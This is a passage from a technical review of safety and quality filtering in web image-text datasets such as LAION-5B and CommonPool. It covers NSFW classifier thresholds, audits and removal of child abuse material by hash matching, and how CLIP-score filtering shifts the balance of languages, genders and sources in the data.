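On a hand-labelled test set of 3,000 images, the classifier was right 96.1% of the time with ViT-L/14 embeddings and 96.0% with ViT-B/32. LAION describes this set as balanced, so presumably half the images were unsafe, compared with about 3% of LAION-5B. If the errors were split evenly between safe and unsafe images, the classifier would wrongly tag 4% of safe images. But it tagged only 3% of all images in LAION-5B, so its false positive rate there must have been lower.

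The precision of the tags depends heavily on the classifier's false-positive rate. If the classifier tags 3% of all images, a false-positive rate of 2% would make two-thirds of its tags wrong, while a rate of 0.5% would make only about a sixth wrong. These estimates assume that the miss rate and the false-positive rate still add up to about 8%, as they would on a balanced test with 96% accuracy. The lower false-positive rate is more plausible because the classifier made almost no false positives on pictures without people in the test by Leu and colleagues, but pictures of people are harder to classify.

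Q16's developers trained it on photographs that people had rated from 1 (immoral or blameworthy) to 5 (moral or praiseworthy). According to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), they trained it to classify images with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate. The photographs included little explicit nudity, so Q16 doesn't detect it well. *Safe Latent Diffusion* therefore combined Q16 with NudeNet and counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. Q16 can't replace p_unsafe for a developer who needs to detect both violence and sexual content.

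### The Stanford audit

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, examined LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies the misuse of technology. He couldn't check the images by looking at them, because US law prohibits most researchers from viewing or possessing such material.

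He relied mainly on hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. An exact hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single pixel changes. A perceptual hash changes only a little, so it can also match resized or compressed copies.

In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel described how his team combined several methods:

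1. The team chose links that seemed most likely to lead to illegal images, based on their captions and on LAION's own scores for unsafe content.
2. It submitted these links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images.
3. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may lawfully view such material, checked the matches.
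4. For confirmed matches, the team used the dataset's CLIP embeddings to find similar images and submitted those to PhotoDNA too.
5. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, looked for abuse images that weren't yet in any database, and C3P reviewed the ones it scored highest.
6. The team compared exact hashes from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children with the hashes in LAION's metadata.

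According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, nobody on the team viewed abuse images, and the team reported the matches to child protection organisations.

Thiel needed the first step because he could send PhotoDNA only about five queries a second. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years.

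Searching for similar embeddings worked well. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the dataset, the team started with 27 matches and found 2,773 similar images, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of those still online (4.5%). These were copies of 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times. CLIP's embeddings therefore contained information that helped to find illegal images LAION's own filter had let through.

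404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that the audit found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was almost certainly higher, because hash databases are incomplete and about 30% of the links that the team checked were already dead. An image behind a dead link may still have been online when somebody downloaded the dataset to train a model. Thiel told Hendrix that his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

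Thiel criticised LAION for designing its filter without consulting child safety organisations. He said some of the filter's keywords made little sense. One was a legal term for being under age, which a model trained on web captions is unlikely to associate with a picture. Hash matching during the crawl could have removed every image already in the organisations' databases. His criticism seems fair, since LAION had known since 2021 that its filter might let illegal images through. LAION's lead engineer wrote that year, in a message quoted by 404 Media, that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

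### Re-LAION-5B

In August 2024, LAION published Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned dataset. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) reports that LAION removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with hashes from C3P, the Internet Watch Foundation (a British child protection organisation) and Thiel. LAION didn't have to open any of the links because it had already computed exact hashes of the images in early 2023, for an unrelated study of dataset security. Storing hashes when first downloading the images for a web dataset can make later checks much easier.

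LAION presents 2,236 as the sum of the matches from its three partners, but they add up to more than that:

| Source of the hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| C3P | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 |
| Thiel | 1,714 |
| Sum | 2,861 |
| Total that LAION reports | 2,236 |

Overlap between the lists could explain the difference of 625. A link that matched both C3P's list and Thiel's, for example, would count twice in the sum but once in the total. This is plausible because C3P had checked many of Thiel's matches. It would mean up to 55% of C3P's matches were also on his list. LAION doesn't report the overlap, so outsiders can't confirm this.

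LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" for the links to abuse images known to its partners, and says most of the links were probably dead. It also claims that this number disproves estimates of many thousands of illegal images. That claim goes too far, because LAION compared exact hashes, which miss altered copies of known images, and no list of known images can reveal new ones. Hong and colleagues likewise note that a dataset without hash matches may still contain illegal images that no organisation has recorded.

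LAION also subtracts Thiel's 1,008 confirmed images from the total and assumes that the remaining 1,228 links were dead. But Thiel didn't check every link in the dataset, so an image he hadn't confirmed could still have been online.

Hash matches can also be wrong. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), which introduced PixelProse, a dataset of images with detailed captions, reports a PhotoDNA check of a sample from CommonPool. It concludes that the flagged images were probably false positives, since Google's Gemini didn't flag them. That is weak evidence, and C3P's staff could have checked the images properly.

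To reduce the risk from unknown images, LAION also removed images by their p_unsafe scores. It released two versions:

- Re-LAION-5B-research leaves out images with a p_unsafe above 0.95 if their captions also contain suspicious keywords, which LAION based on recommendations from child protection organisations. This removed 1.1% of the original dataset, or 65 million pairs.
- Re-LAION-5B-research-safe leaves out every image above 0.45, whatever its caption. This removed 3.0%, or 176 million pairs.

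The second version is better for most purposes, because an explicit image can have an uninformative caption. LAION uses the same 0.45 cut for all datasets it derives from Re-LAION-5B. Even the stricter version should contain about 5.67 billion pairs, but LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5.53 billion and doesn't account for the other 150 million or so.

Thiel warns, as do Hong and colleagues, that publishing a cleaned dataset could reveal links to abuse images, because anyone with an old copy could compare the two and see what is missing. LAION argues that the comparison is safe because the illegal links are hidden among tens of millions of others. It encourages people who still have an old copy to remove everything that is missing from the new version.

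Other researchers now build on the cleaned version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, presents new captions for images from Re-LAION-5B. Any mistakes in LAION's cleaning can therefore carry over into newer datasets.

### Did p_unsafe already identify the illegal images?

Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's classifier had given most of the abuse images he found a probability above 90% of being unsafe. This is poor evidence that the classifier worked, because his team had started its search with the images that the classifier rated most unsafe, and so would mainly find images with high scores.

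LAION's hash matching is a fairer test because LAION compared the C3P and Internet Watch Foundation hashes with the entire dataset, regardless of score. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of matches had a p_unsafe above 0.99 and that the lowest was 0.95.

However, the same announcement mentions 92 samples from Thiel that scored below 0.95. Both statements can be true only if none of the 92 were among the final 2,236 matches. This could have happened if, for instance, the files behind those links had changed since LAION computed its hashes. LAION may also have overlooked the 92 samples when it described the scores. The announcement doesn't include enough information to tell.

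The disagreement makes little difference to the result. Even if all 92 are among the 2,236 matches, 96% of the matches scored at least 0.95. If p_unsafe were unrelated to whether an image was illegal, only about 3% of the matches, or 68, would have scored above 0.45. So the classifier had already ranked nearly all the known abuse images among the most unsafe in the dataset. There is no comparable evidence for unknown images.

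In 2022, LAION could have avoided most of the known cases by deleting the images it had tagged, which made up 3% of its data. Its decision to leave them in did more harm than the classifier's errors.

A high p_unsafe score doesn't show that an image is illegal. About 79,000 images scored above 0.45 for every one that matched a hash. The two methods work best together. Hash matching finds known abuse images so they can be reported, and a p_unsafe threshold removes explicit images in general. LAION concluded that filters alone aren't reliable enough and recommends that dataset builders get hash lists from child protection organisations.

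### Thresholds in model training

Developers who train on LAION's data can set their own p_unsafe threshold and keep only the images that score below it, so a lower threshold is stricter. According to Thiel, the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad selection of LAION-5B that included images tagged as unsafe. For version 2.0, Stability AI kept only images with a score below 0.1, according to its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*.

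Stability AI soon relaxed the filter. It trained the 2.0 models further to make version 2.1, mostly with a threshold of 0.98. The lower-resolution model got 220,000 additional steps at 0.98, while the higher-resolution one got 55,000 at 0.1 and then 155,000 at 0.98.

A threshold of 0.1 probably removes many harmless pictures of people, leaving a model fewer examples to learn bodies from, which might explain the change. But a threshold of 0.98 is very loose. LAION chose 0.45 to remove most sexual images, so many images scoring between 0.45 and 0.98 are probably explicit. If LAION's figures are right, that threshold of 0.98 would still have excluded most of the known abuse images, since nearly all of them scored above 0.99.

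Developers still use p_unsafe in 2026. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) trained a fast version of the image generator FLUX.1-dev on LAION-Pop, a subset of LAION-5B, keeping only images with p_unsafe scores below 0.2. The paper calls this threshold conservative and reports that over 90% of LAION-Pop falls below it.

| p_unsafe threshold | Where it was used | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | – |
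| 0.2 | *Haste Makes Waste?* | Under 10% of LAION-Pop |
| 0.45 | Re-LAION-5B-research-safe | 3.0% of LAION-5B |
| 0.5 | LAION's unsafe tag | 2.9% to 3.3%, depending on language |
| 0.98 | Most of the extra training for Stable Diffusion 2.1 | – |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 hardly changes how much of LAION-5B a developer removes, so few images can have scores in between. This may not be true near the ends of the scale. Before a developer chooses a threshold such as 0.1 or 0.98, it's worth counting how many images are harmless in a sample of those that would be removed or readmitted.

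Removing explicit images has another benefit, because a model that learns from both adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contains no abuse images. In the passages of his report that 404 Media quotes, Thiel treats this ability as a separate problem, which the abuse images probably make worse. Deleting 2,236 links can't solve that problem, and Thiel told Hendrix that such datasets need bigger changes, such as leaving out explicit images or images of children.

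### Hateful captions

An image filter can't detect a hateful caption on a harmless picture. LAION's classifier uses only the image's embedding, so an ordinary portrait gets the same p_unsafe score whether its caption is a name or a racial slur. The CLIP score doesn't solve this either, because an abusive caption can still fit its picture.

*Into the LAIONs Den* (Birhane and colleagues, 2023) tested whether filtering out unsafe images also removes harmful captions, using a sample of LAION's English captions. The researchers scored the captions with pysentimiento, a program that estimates the probability that a text is hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone, and compared the results for images above and below LAION's p_unsafe threshold of 0.5. Removing the images above the threshold removed some of the harmful captions, but some of the images that passed still had hateful and targeted captions.

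Birhane and colleagues recommend using image and text filters together. The overlap they found suggests that a p_unsafe filter will remove some abusive captions, presumably because many describe sexual images in degrading terms. However, a developer who wants to remove hate speech needs a text filter. Text classifiers also make mistakes, such as flagging a caption that quotes a slur to criticise it, so they need the same checks for misses and false positives as image filters.

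### Abuse images in a filter's own training data

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) reported that NudeNet, a dataset for training nudity detectors, contained child sexual abuse images. NudeNet has more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult websites, and had been available for download since June 2019. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, C3P describes nearly 680 images that it knows or suspects to be abuse images or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed victims whom C3P or others had already identified.

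That is about one image in 1,000, compared with one matched link in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) also reviewed images manually, while LAION only matched hashes. Still, a higher concentration is expected in a dataset of largely explicit images. C3P didn't search for previously unknown abuse images, so there could be more.

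C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the NudeNet dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 the classifier. *Safe Latent Diffusion* used NudeNet to label explicit images, and *Haste Makes Waste?* used the NudeNet detector in 2026.

Anyone training a new filter on explicit images should therefore have a child protection organisation check the images before downloading or sharing the full set. C3P also recommends that university ethics boards ask where such data comes from. C3P asked the site that hosted NudeNet to remove the images, and they are no longer available there, but that doesn't affect the copies people downloaded in the preceding six years.

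## Auditing which pairs the CLIP score keeps and discards

CLIP-score filtering is meant to remove image-caption pairs with bad captions, and it discards most of the pairs that a crawler collects. Audits since 2021 have found that the share of pairs kept, called the pass rate, also varies with the language of the caption, the website and the people in the picture. Images also score higher when the words of the caption are printed in them.

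### False captions above the threshold

Soon after LAION released LAION-400M, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, tested whether a demeaning caption could pass the dataset's CLIP score threshold of 0.3. They used a portrait of the American astronaut Eileen Collins in front of a US flag. An accurate caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, while one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. The filter would have discarded the photograph with the accurate caption and kept it with the false one.

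The same thing happened with Barack Obama's official portrait. A caption describing him as a former president scored below 0.3, while one that called his presidency illegal and repeated the false claim that he was born in Kenya scored above it.

These examples show that such errors are possible, but not how common they are. Birhane and colleagues wrote the captions themselves and call the results "corner cases", although they stress how easy it was to produce them. The two captions for Collins also differ in more than one word. The false one mentions her smile and her orange jumpsuit, both visible, which may have raised its score. A cleaner test would replace only "astronaut" with "housewife".

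Birhane and colleagues also searched the finished dataset for captions containing certain words, then counted how many of these pairs had a sexual term in the caption or web address. Such terms appeared in 28% of the 37,769 pairs with "Latina" and 34% of the 34,516 pairs with "desi", a word for South Asian people and culture. These shares may be too high because the list of sexual terms included "hot". If the program matched parts of words, it would also have counted pairs containing "photo" or "hotel".

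Even with exact counts, auditors couldn't tell whether the filter had made the problem worse, because LAION didn't save the rejected pairs they would need for comparison.

### Pass rates in CommonPool

Auditors can make this comparison with CommonPool because DataComp's researchers released it without filtering it by CLIP score. Hong and colleagues used ViT-L/14 to score the 12.8 million pairs in its smallest version and kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million. They then calculated pass rates for different groups of pairs.

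CommonPool doesn't record who appears in a picture, so the auditors had to infer which groups were represented. They searched captions for identity words, ran a face-analysis program on a sample of images, detected the language of captions and looked up where websites were based.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed the CLIP filter much less often than captions with other identity words. CLIP wasn't trained to detect offensive text, but the result resembles what earlier researchers found when they audited a word blocklist for text datasets.

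The comparison is only with other identity words, so a term can rank low among them and still pass more often than the average caption. Captions that mention a woman or women passed 61% of the time, twice the average, presumably because nearly all of them are in English and describe something visible. Hong and colleagues left out "black" and "white" because these words mostly described clothes.

They also looked for words whose pass rate depended on the gender mentioned in the same caption. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often in captions that mentioned women, while "technology", "career" and "person" passed more often in captions that mentioned men. They interpret this as a preference for stereotypes, which is plausible, but they chose the words with the widest gaps from a longer list, so some of those gaps are probably due to chance.

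### How a small gap in pass rates grows

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where groups that are already rare in the raw pool also have lower pass rates. Their most detailed example is gender. They ran Amazon's face-analysis program, Rekognition, on 100,000 images and analysed the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Before filtering, images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1%. The pass rate for male-labelled images was 3.8 percentage points higher, and after filtering they outnumbered female-labelled images by 63.9%.

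It may seem odd that a gap of 3.8 points can add over 20 points to the surplus. The reason is that filtering multiplies the ratio between the groups:

ratio after = ratio before × (male pass rate / female pass rate)

The ratio rose from 1.421 to 1.639, so the male pass rate must have been 1.639 / 1.421 = 1.153 times the female one. If 15.3% of the female pass rate is 3.8 points, that rate is about 24.8%, and the male rate is about 28.6%. For 11,000 images, this gives approximately:

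| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Male surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 4,544 | 6,456 | 42% |
| Pass rate | 24.8% | 28.6% | – |
| After filtering | 1,126 | 1,845 | 64% |

The share of images labelled female falls from 41% to 38%, which makes the same change look smaller. A report on a filter should give both figures.

The same 3.8-point gap in pass rates increases the male surplus more when the filter is strict. The surplus would rise from 42% to only 49% with pass rates of 80% and 83.8%, but to 96% with pass rates of 10% and 13.8%.

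The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 5.5 points. Hong and colleagues also labelled the faces a second way, by comparing each face's CLIP embedding with those of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own gender and race, and using the labels of the closest matches. With these labels, 608 of 2,444 female-labelled images passed (24.9%), compared with 847 of 3,070 male-labelled ones (27.6%). This gap of 2.7 points is in the same direction, but it could be as small as 0.4. The second method is not fully independent of the first, because it used the same images.

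Among the youngest people, images labelled female were more common and passed the filter more often, but above the age of 20 both patterns reversed. The filter therefore disadvantaged older women and younger men, which can't be seen from the overall gap.

### Race, language and region

Images labelled Black had the highest pass rate, followed by those labelled Latino, White and Asian. This doesn't fit the pattern of exclusion amplification, because White faces made up 66.8% of the images before filtering but had the second-lowest pass rate. Among images labelled Black, 35% of those labelled as men passed, compared with 29% of those labelled as women.

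These labels came only from the comparison with the Chicago portraits. In a test on 160 other portraits from the same database, the method correctly identified the stated race 90.6% of the time, but only 65% of the time for Latina women. It probably makes more mistakes on ordinary web images, which are less uniform than portraits from one collection.

The differences between languages are much larger. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. The filter keeps 30 of every 100 pairs in the pool, and about 17 of those 30 are English. The other 13 come from the remaining 64.5 pairs, so only about 20% of those pass. Filtering raises the English share of the data from 36% to 57%.

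This isn't surprising, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Among the other languages, Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the highest pass rates. Across all languages with at least 100 captions in the sample, the more common ones generally passed more often, so exclusion amplification does occur here. LAION used a multilingual encoder for its non-English captions, so these pass rates don't apply directly to that part of LAION-5B.

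Pairs from the web domains of non-Western countries, or from websites hosted outside the West, also passed less often than their Western counterparts. When Hong and colleagues repeated the comparison with English captions only, the gap shrank, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates. Language therefore explains much of the regional gap, but not all of it.

### Why the gaps don't prove a cause

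A low pass rate can mean that CLIP underrates good captions about a group, or that the group's captions are worse. For example, if websites that publish pictures of older women write less careful alt-text than other sites, even a perfect filter would discard more of those pairs. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and say they couldn't measure caption quality across CommonPool.

The auditors argue that the gaps matter whatever their cause, because people are still missing from the training data. That is right for someone who wants to know what a dataset contains, but a developer who wants to fix the gaps needs to know the cause. The developer can switch to a different encoder if CLIP is at fault, but has to rewrite the captions if they are bad.

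### Which websites pass

Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website category, 20 percentage points above the next, which fits DataComp's finding that pairs from Shutterstock score unusually high. Online shops were also common among the individual sites with the highest rates. Both kinds of business depend on customers finding pictures through search, so they have good reason to write accurate captions.

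The filter therefore favours many images that their owners sell. Hong and colleagues found watermarked pictures from stock-photo sites, as well as small previews without watermarks. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to each other, also had a high pass rate. Pass rates don't show whether training on such material is legal, but filtering by CLIP score is likely to produce a dataset with a larger share of it than the web as a whole.

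Pairs from popular American and British news sites passed the filter more often than pairs from popular news sites in other countries, and the pass rate for *The New York Times* was well above average. But the pass rate for news and media as a whole was below average.

Sexually explicit material also got through. Hong and colleagues could categorise the websites of about 400,000 pairs, and 4,104 of these pairs came from sites classed as unsafe, mostly because of pornography, nudity, violence or extremism. DataComp had already removed the content its own safety filters detected. Filtering by CLIP score kept 1,038 of the 4,104, or 25%, only slightly below the average of 30%.

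Hong and colleagues then read the captions from these sites and found 211 that were sexually explicit, of which 11 (5%) passed the CLIP-score filter. The filter therefore removed most of the explicit captions they found, though it wasn't designed to. Scaled up to the full 12.8 billion pairs, the 11 captions correspond to about 350,000, but with so few cases the 95% interval is wide, roughly 180,000 to 630,000. Hong and colleagues' own range of 250,000 to 450,000 seems too narrow. They regard their figures as lower bounds, because they read only English captions from sites already classed as unsafe and didn't examine the images.

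### Captions printed in the image

CLIP can match a caption to an image based on text that appears in the image. If a book cover shows the title and the caption repeats it, the pair can score high even if CLIP recognises nothing else in the picture.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, examined 500 LAION pairs by hand to see what connected each caption to its image:

| What the caption matches | Share of pairs |
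|---|---|
| The visual content, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| The visual content, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both the visual content and the printed text | 19.1% |
| Only the printed text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

In about 40% of the pairs, then, the printed text matched the caption, and in about 20% it was the only thing that did.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, used text-recognition software to look for caption words in nearly two billion LAION images. They found text in 54.6% of the images. In 33.4% of all images, the text included at least one word from the caption, and they call such captions parrot captions. This is somewhat below the 40% that Maini and colleagues found, partly because the software misreads some words.

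To find out how much the text in the images contributes to the score, Lin and colleagues painted over it and scored the images again with ViT-B/32. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over similar areas at random lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. The average without text is below LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3 but above LAION-5B's threshold of 0.28.

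It is harder to show how many parrot captions the filter added to the dataset. Lin and colleagues compared LAION with CC12M, whose developers selected web images by fixed rules instead of CLIP scores. In CC12M, 37.1% of images contained text, and 6.2% of caption words also appeared in the image, compared with 15.4% in LAION. This is consistent with CLIP giving such pairs higher scores, but CC12M's other rules could also explain the difference. A direct test would measure the share of parrot captions in a raw pool before and after filtering.

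Parrot captions are bad training data for a model that has to recognise objects. Lin and colleagues grouped LAION pairs by how much their score dropped when the text was gone, and trained a small model on three million pairs from each group:

| Drop in CLIP score without the text | Average CLIP score before | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (score rose) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
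| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

Model accuracy fell at each step up in CLIP score, so the groups with the highest scores produced the worst models. This is the strongest evidence that a high score doesn't always mean a useful pair.

Text in an image does little harm to training if the caption doesn't repeat it. Lin and colleagues trained the same model on different selections of image-caption pairs. It reached 20.4% accuracy on ImageNet with a random selection, and 19.3% when every image contained text but shared no words with its caption. When every word of the caption appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2%.

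### Removing pairs that only match by text

The simplest remedy is to delete all images that contain text. On 12 million LAION pairs, this raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B model from 31.4% to 37.0%. But it also discards images with useful visual content, such as a wine bottle with a label.

T-MARS, the method that gave Maini and colleagues their title, tries to keep those pictures. It works in three steps:

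1. A program finds the areas of the image that contain text, without reading them, and fills them with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
2. CLIP scores the masked image against the original caption.
3. The program drops the pairs with the lowest new scores, usually half of them. The model then trains on the original, unmasked images of the remaining pairs.

Maini and colleagues compared ordinary CLIP-score filtering with filtering on scores computed after masking the text in each image, using 64 million pairs from LAION-400M. A ViT-B/32 model trained on all the pairs reached 20.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Training on the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores gave 20.1%, so a stricter cut didn't help. Training on the half with the highest scores after masking gave 25.8%. Both selections were the same size, so the gain came from ignoring the text.

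On DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, T-MARS reached 33.0%, compared with 27.3% for the top 30% by CLIP score. (The abstract claims a gain of 6.5 points, but that belongs to a combination of T-MARS with another filter, which reached 33.8%.)

T-MARS still makes many mistakes. Among the 500 pairs that Maini and colleagues had labelled by hand, it removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text in the image matched the caption. But it also removed 50 of the 96 in which both the text and the visual content matched, and 76 of the 234 whose images had no text. A developer who needs every usable picture of a rare subject might find that it discards too many.

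Some models also need to read text in images. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can describe images and answer questions about them, on different sets of three million pairs. On TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, BLIP answered 15.4% of questions correctly after training on a random selection, 13.7% after training only on images without text, and 19.1% after training only on images with text. For questions about pictures in general, the order was reversed, with scores of 71.1%, 71.2% and 68.9% respectively. Somebody training a model to recognise hateful memes should therefore keep a good number of images with text.

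### Whether the losses reach trained models

Hong and colleagues didn't train any models, so their pass rates can't show whether a model trained on the filtered data recognises, say, older women less reliably. The best evidence on trained models concerns countries, cultures and incomes.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion pairs from the web. They removed harmful images and personal information but didn't filter by quality or language. They also used CLIP ViT-L/14 to select a filtered set of five billion pairs with English alt-text. They report that such filtering reduces the cultural diversity that models learn, even at this scale.

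This is the most direct evidence that filtering by CLIP score harms trained models. But a filter that keeps 5% of a pool could reduce diversity by making the dataset smaller, even if it treated all groups alike. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of size by training one model on 100 billion different pairs and another on 10 billion pairs seen ten times each. The first was better at identifying where photographs in Dollar Street, a collection of household items, came from, with an accuracy of 41.7% against 35.9%. For a larger model, the same increase in data raised ImageNet accuracy only from 74.4% to 75.1%.

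A very large pool seems necessary for rare subjects but not for ImageNet's common objects. To isolate the effect of the CLIP score, a researcher would have to compare the filtered pairs with an equally large random sample of unfiltered English pairs.

Language filtering alone can widen the gap between rich and poor households. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, trained one set of models only on images with English captions and another on images from all over the world, with the captions translated into English. Both sets therefore learned from English text, and they trained for equally long. These are the average accuracies:

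| Test | English captions only | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |

The overall difference on Dollar Street between the models trained on English-only data and those trained on worldwide data is small, but it varies with household income. The English-only models recognised 62.4% of items from the highest-income households and 29.9% from the lowest-income ones, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap for the models trained on worldwide data was 27.4 points. The English-only models also confused non-Western landmarks with Western ones, such as the Milad Tower in Iran with Toronto's CN Tower.

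A CLIP score from an English encoder acts partly as a language filter, as the pass rates of 48% and 20% show. The results of Pouget and colleagues are therefore relevant, although they didn't filter by CLIP score. CLIP filtering probably has a weaker effect than a strict English-only rule, since many non-English pairs still get through.

A developer who chose between the two datasets by ImageNet accuracy would pick the English one and never notice the worse performance on culturally diverse tests. Pouget and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by training on the worldwide data first and then briefly on English pairs. The resulting models matched or beat the English-only ones on the usual benchmarks and still did better on the culturally diverse tests.

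### How to audit a CLIP-score filter

An audit of a new filter doesn't need billions of pairs, but it does need access to the data before filtering. It can follow five steps:

1. **Sample the raw pool.** Draw pairs at random before applying the filter, and save their scores and links whether they pass or not. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the 3.8 points between male and female faces, an auditor needs about 2,100 pairs from each group. If only one caption in 10,000 mentions a group, that means searching about 21 million.

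2. **Calculate pass rates by group.** Report the number of pairs, the pass rate with its confidence interval, and each group's share before and after filtering. Infer the groups in at least two ways, because face analysis and keywords make different mistakes. Then repeat the comparison within one language and one type of website. If a gap between countries disappears among English captions, the filter mainly discriminates by language.

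3. **Score the same pairs with a second encoder.** Set its threshold so that it keeps the same share of the pool, since the scores aren't on the same scale. If a group passes much more often with the second encoder, the first encoder is probably part of the problem. If the gap stays the same, the captions may be to blame, but the two encoders could also share a bias. An encoder trained on different data is therefore a better choice than another of OpenAI's.

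4. **Read some of the discarded pairs.** Take a few hundred from each group, mix them with pairs that passed, and ask people who don't know the scores whether each caption fits its image. This is the best way to distinguish bad captions from a biased filter.

5. **Change one thing at a time.** Replace a single identity word in a caption, or mask the text in an image, and score the pair again. If many accurate captions drop below the threshold when "man" becomes "woman" and the picture changes to match, the filter has a bias that caption quality can't explain.

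The fourth step is worth working through. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 pairs from each of two groups. The filter keeps 300 from group A and 200 from group B, and readers estimate how many captions in each pile are good. There are two possible results for group B:

| | Good pairs kept | Good pairs discarded | Share of good pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Group B, if its captions are worse | 180 | 48 | 79% |
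| Group B, if the filter is harsher | 180 | 160 | 53% |

Pass rates alone can't distinguish the two cases, because group B's is 20% in both. In the first, the filter finds good pairs equally well for both groups, but group B has fewer of them. In the second, the filter discards nearly half of group B's good pairs.

If the captions are worse, the developer can write new ones for the discarded images. If the filter is harsher, the developer can set a separate threshold for each group, which *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) suggests as a way to maintain diversity. For example, keeping the top 30% of English captions and the top 30% of all others would leave the English share of CommonPool at about 36% instead of raising it to 57%. But a separate threshold only changes how many pairs pass. If the encoder can't read Telugu, the top 30% of Telugu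 captions will be little better than a random selection, so the developer needs an encoder that can read Telugu.

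## When the filter, the model and the test share an encoder

An error in CLIP is hard to notice if CLIP both chose the training data and grades the results. Suppose it doesn't recognise a regional dish. A filter based on CLIP discards most pictures of the dish, a model trained on the rest never learns to draw it, and a test based on CLIP doesn't detect that the drawings are wrong. The stages agree only because they use the same vectors. Projects use CLIP at different stages, so a developer has to check each project's pipeline separately.

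### CLIP chooses the data for later CLIP models

LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to select the English image-text pairs in its datasets, and other researchers trained open versions of CLIP on those datasets. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the original CLIP's training data, so most attempts to reproduce or extend CLIP rely on web datasets such as LAION's, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

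Schuhmann and colleagues admit the problem in their paper on LAION-5B: "through curating with CLIP, we also incur its flaws and model biases".

This chain could hide a missing subject such as the regional dish. If the filter scores captions that name the dish no higher than wrong captions, few of the dish's image-caption pairs pass the threshold, and the new model sees too few examples to learn it. Testing on ImageNet wouldn't reveal the gap unless the dish were one of its 1,000 categories. Comparing the new model with OpenAI's wouldn't help either, because both would fail to recognize the dish.

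A researcher can expose the gap by training the same model on the same pool with and without the filter, then testing both versions on the missing subject. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) lists public models already trained both ways on CommonPool, including one trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs and one of the same design trained on the 384 million that passed a CLIP-score filter. If the unfiltered model recognises the dish better despite doing worse on ImageNet, the filter is probably the cause.

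Repeating the training gets harder as image links stop working. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) could recover only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million image-text pairs in DataComp's smallest pool, or 69%.

### Whether the student only copies the teacher

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *MetaCLIP 2* that datasets filtered by CLIP "resemble distillation of an existing CLIP teacher model". Distillation means training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model.

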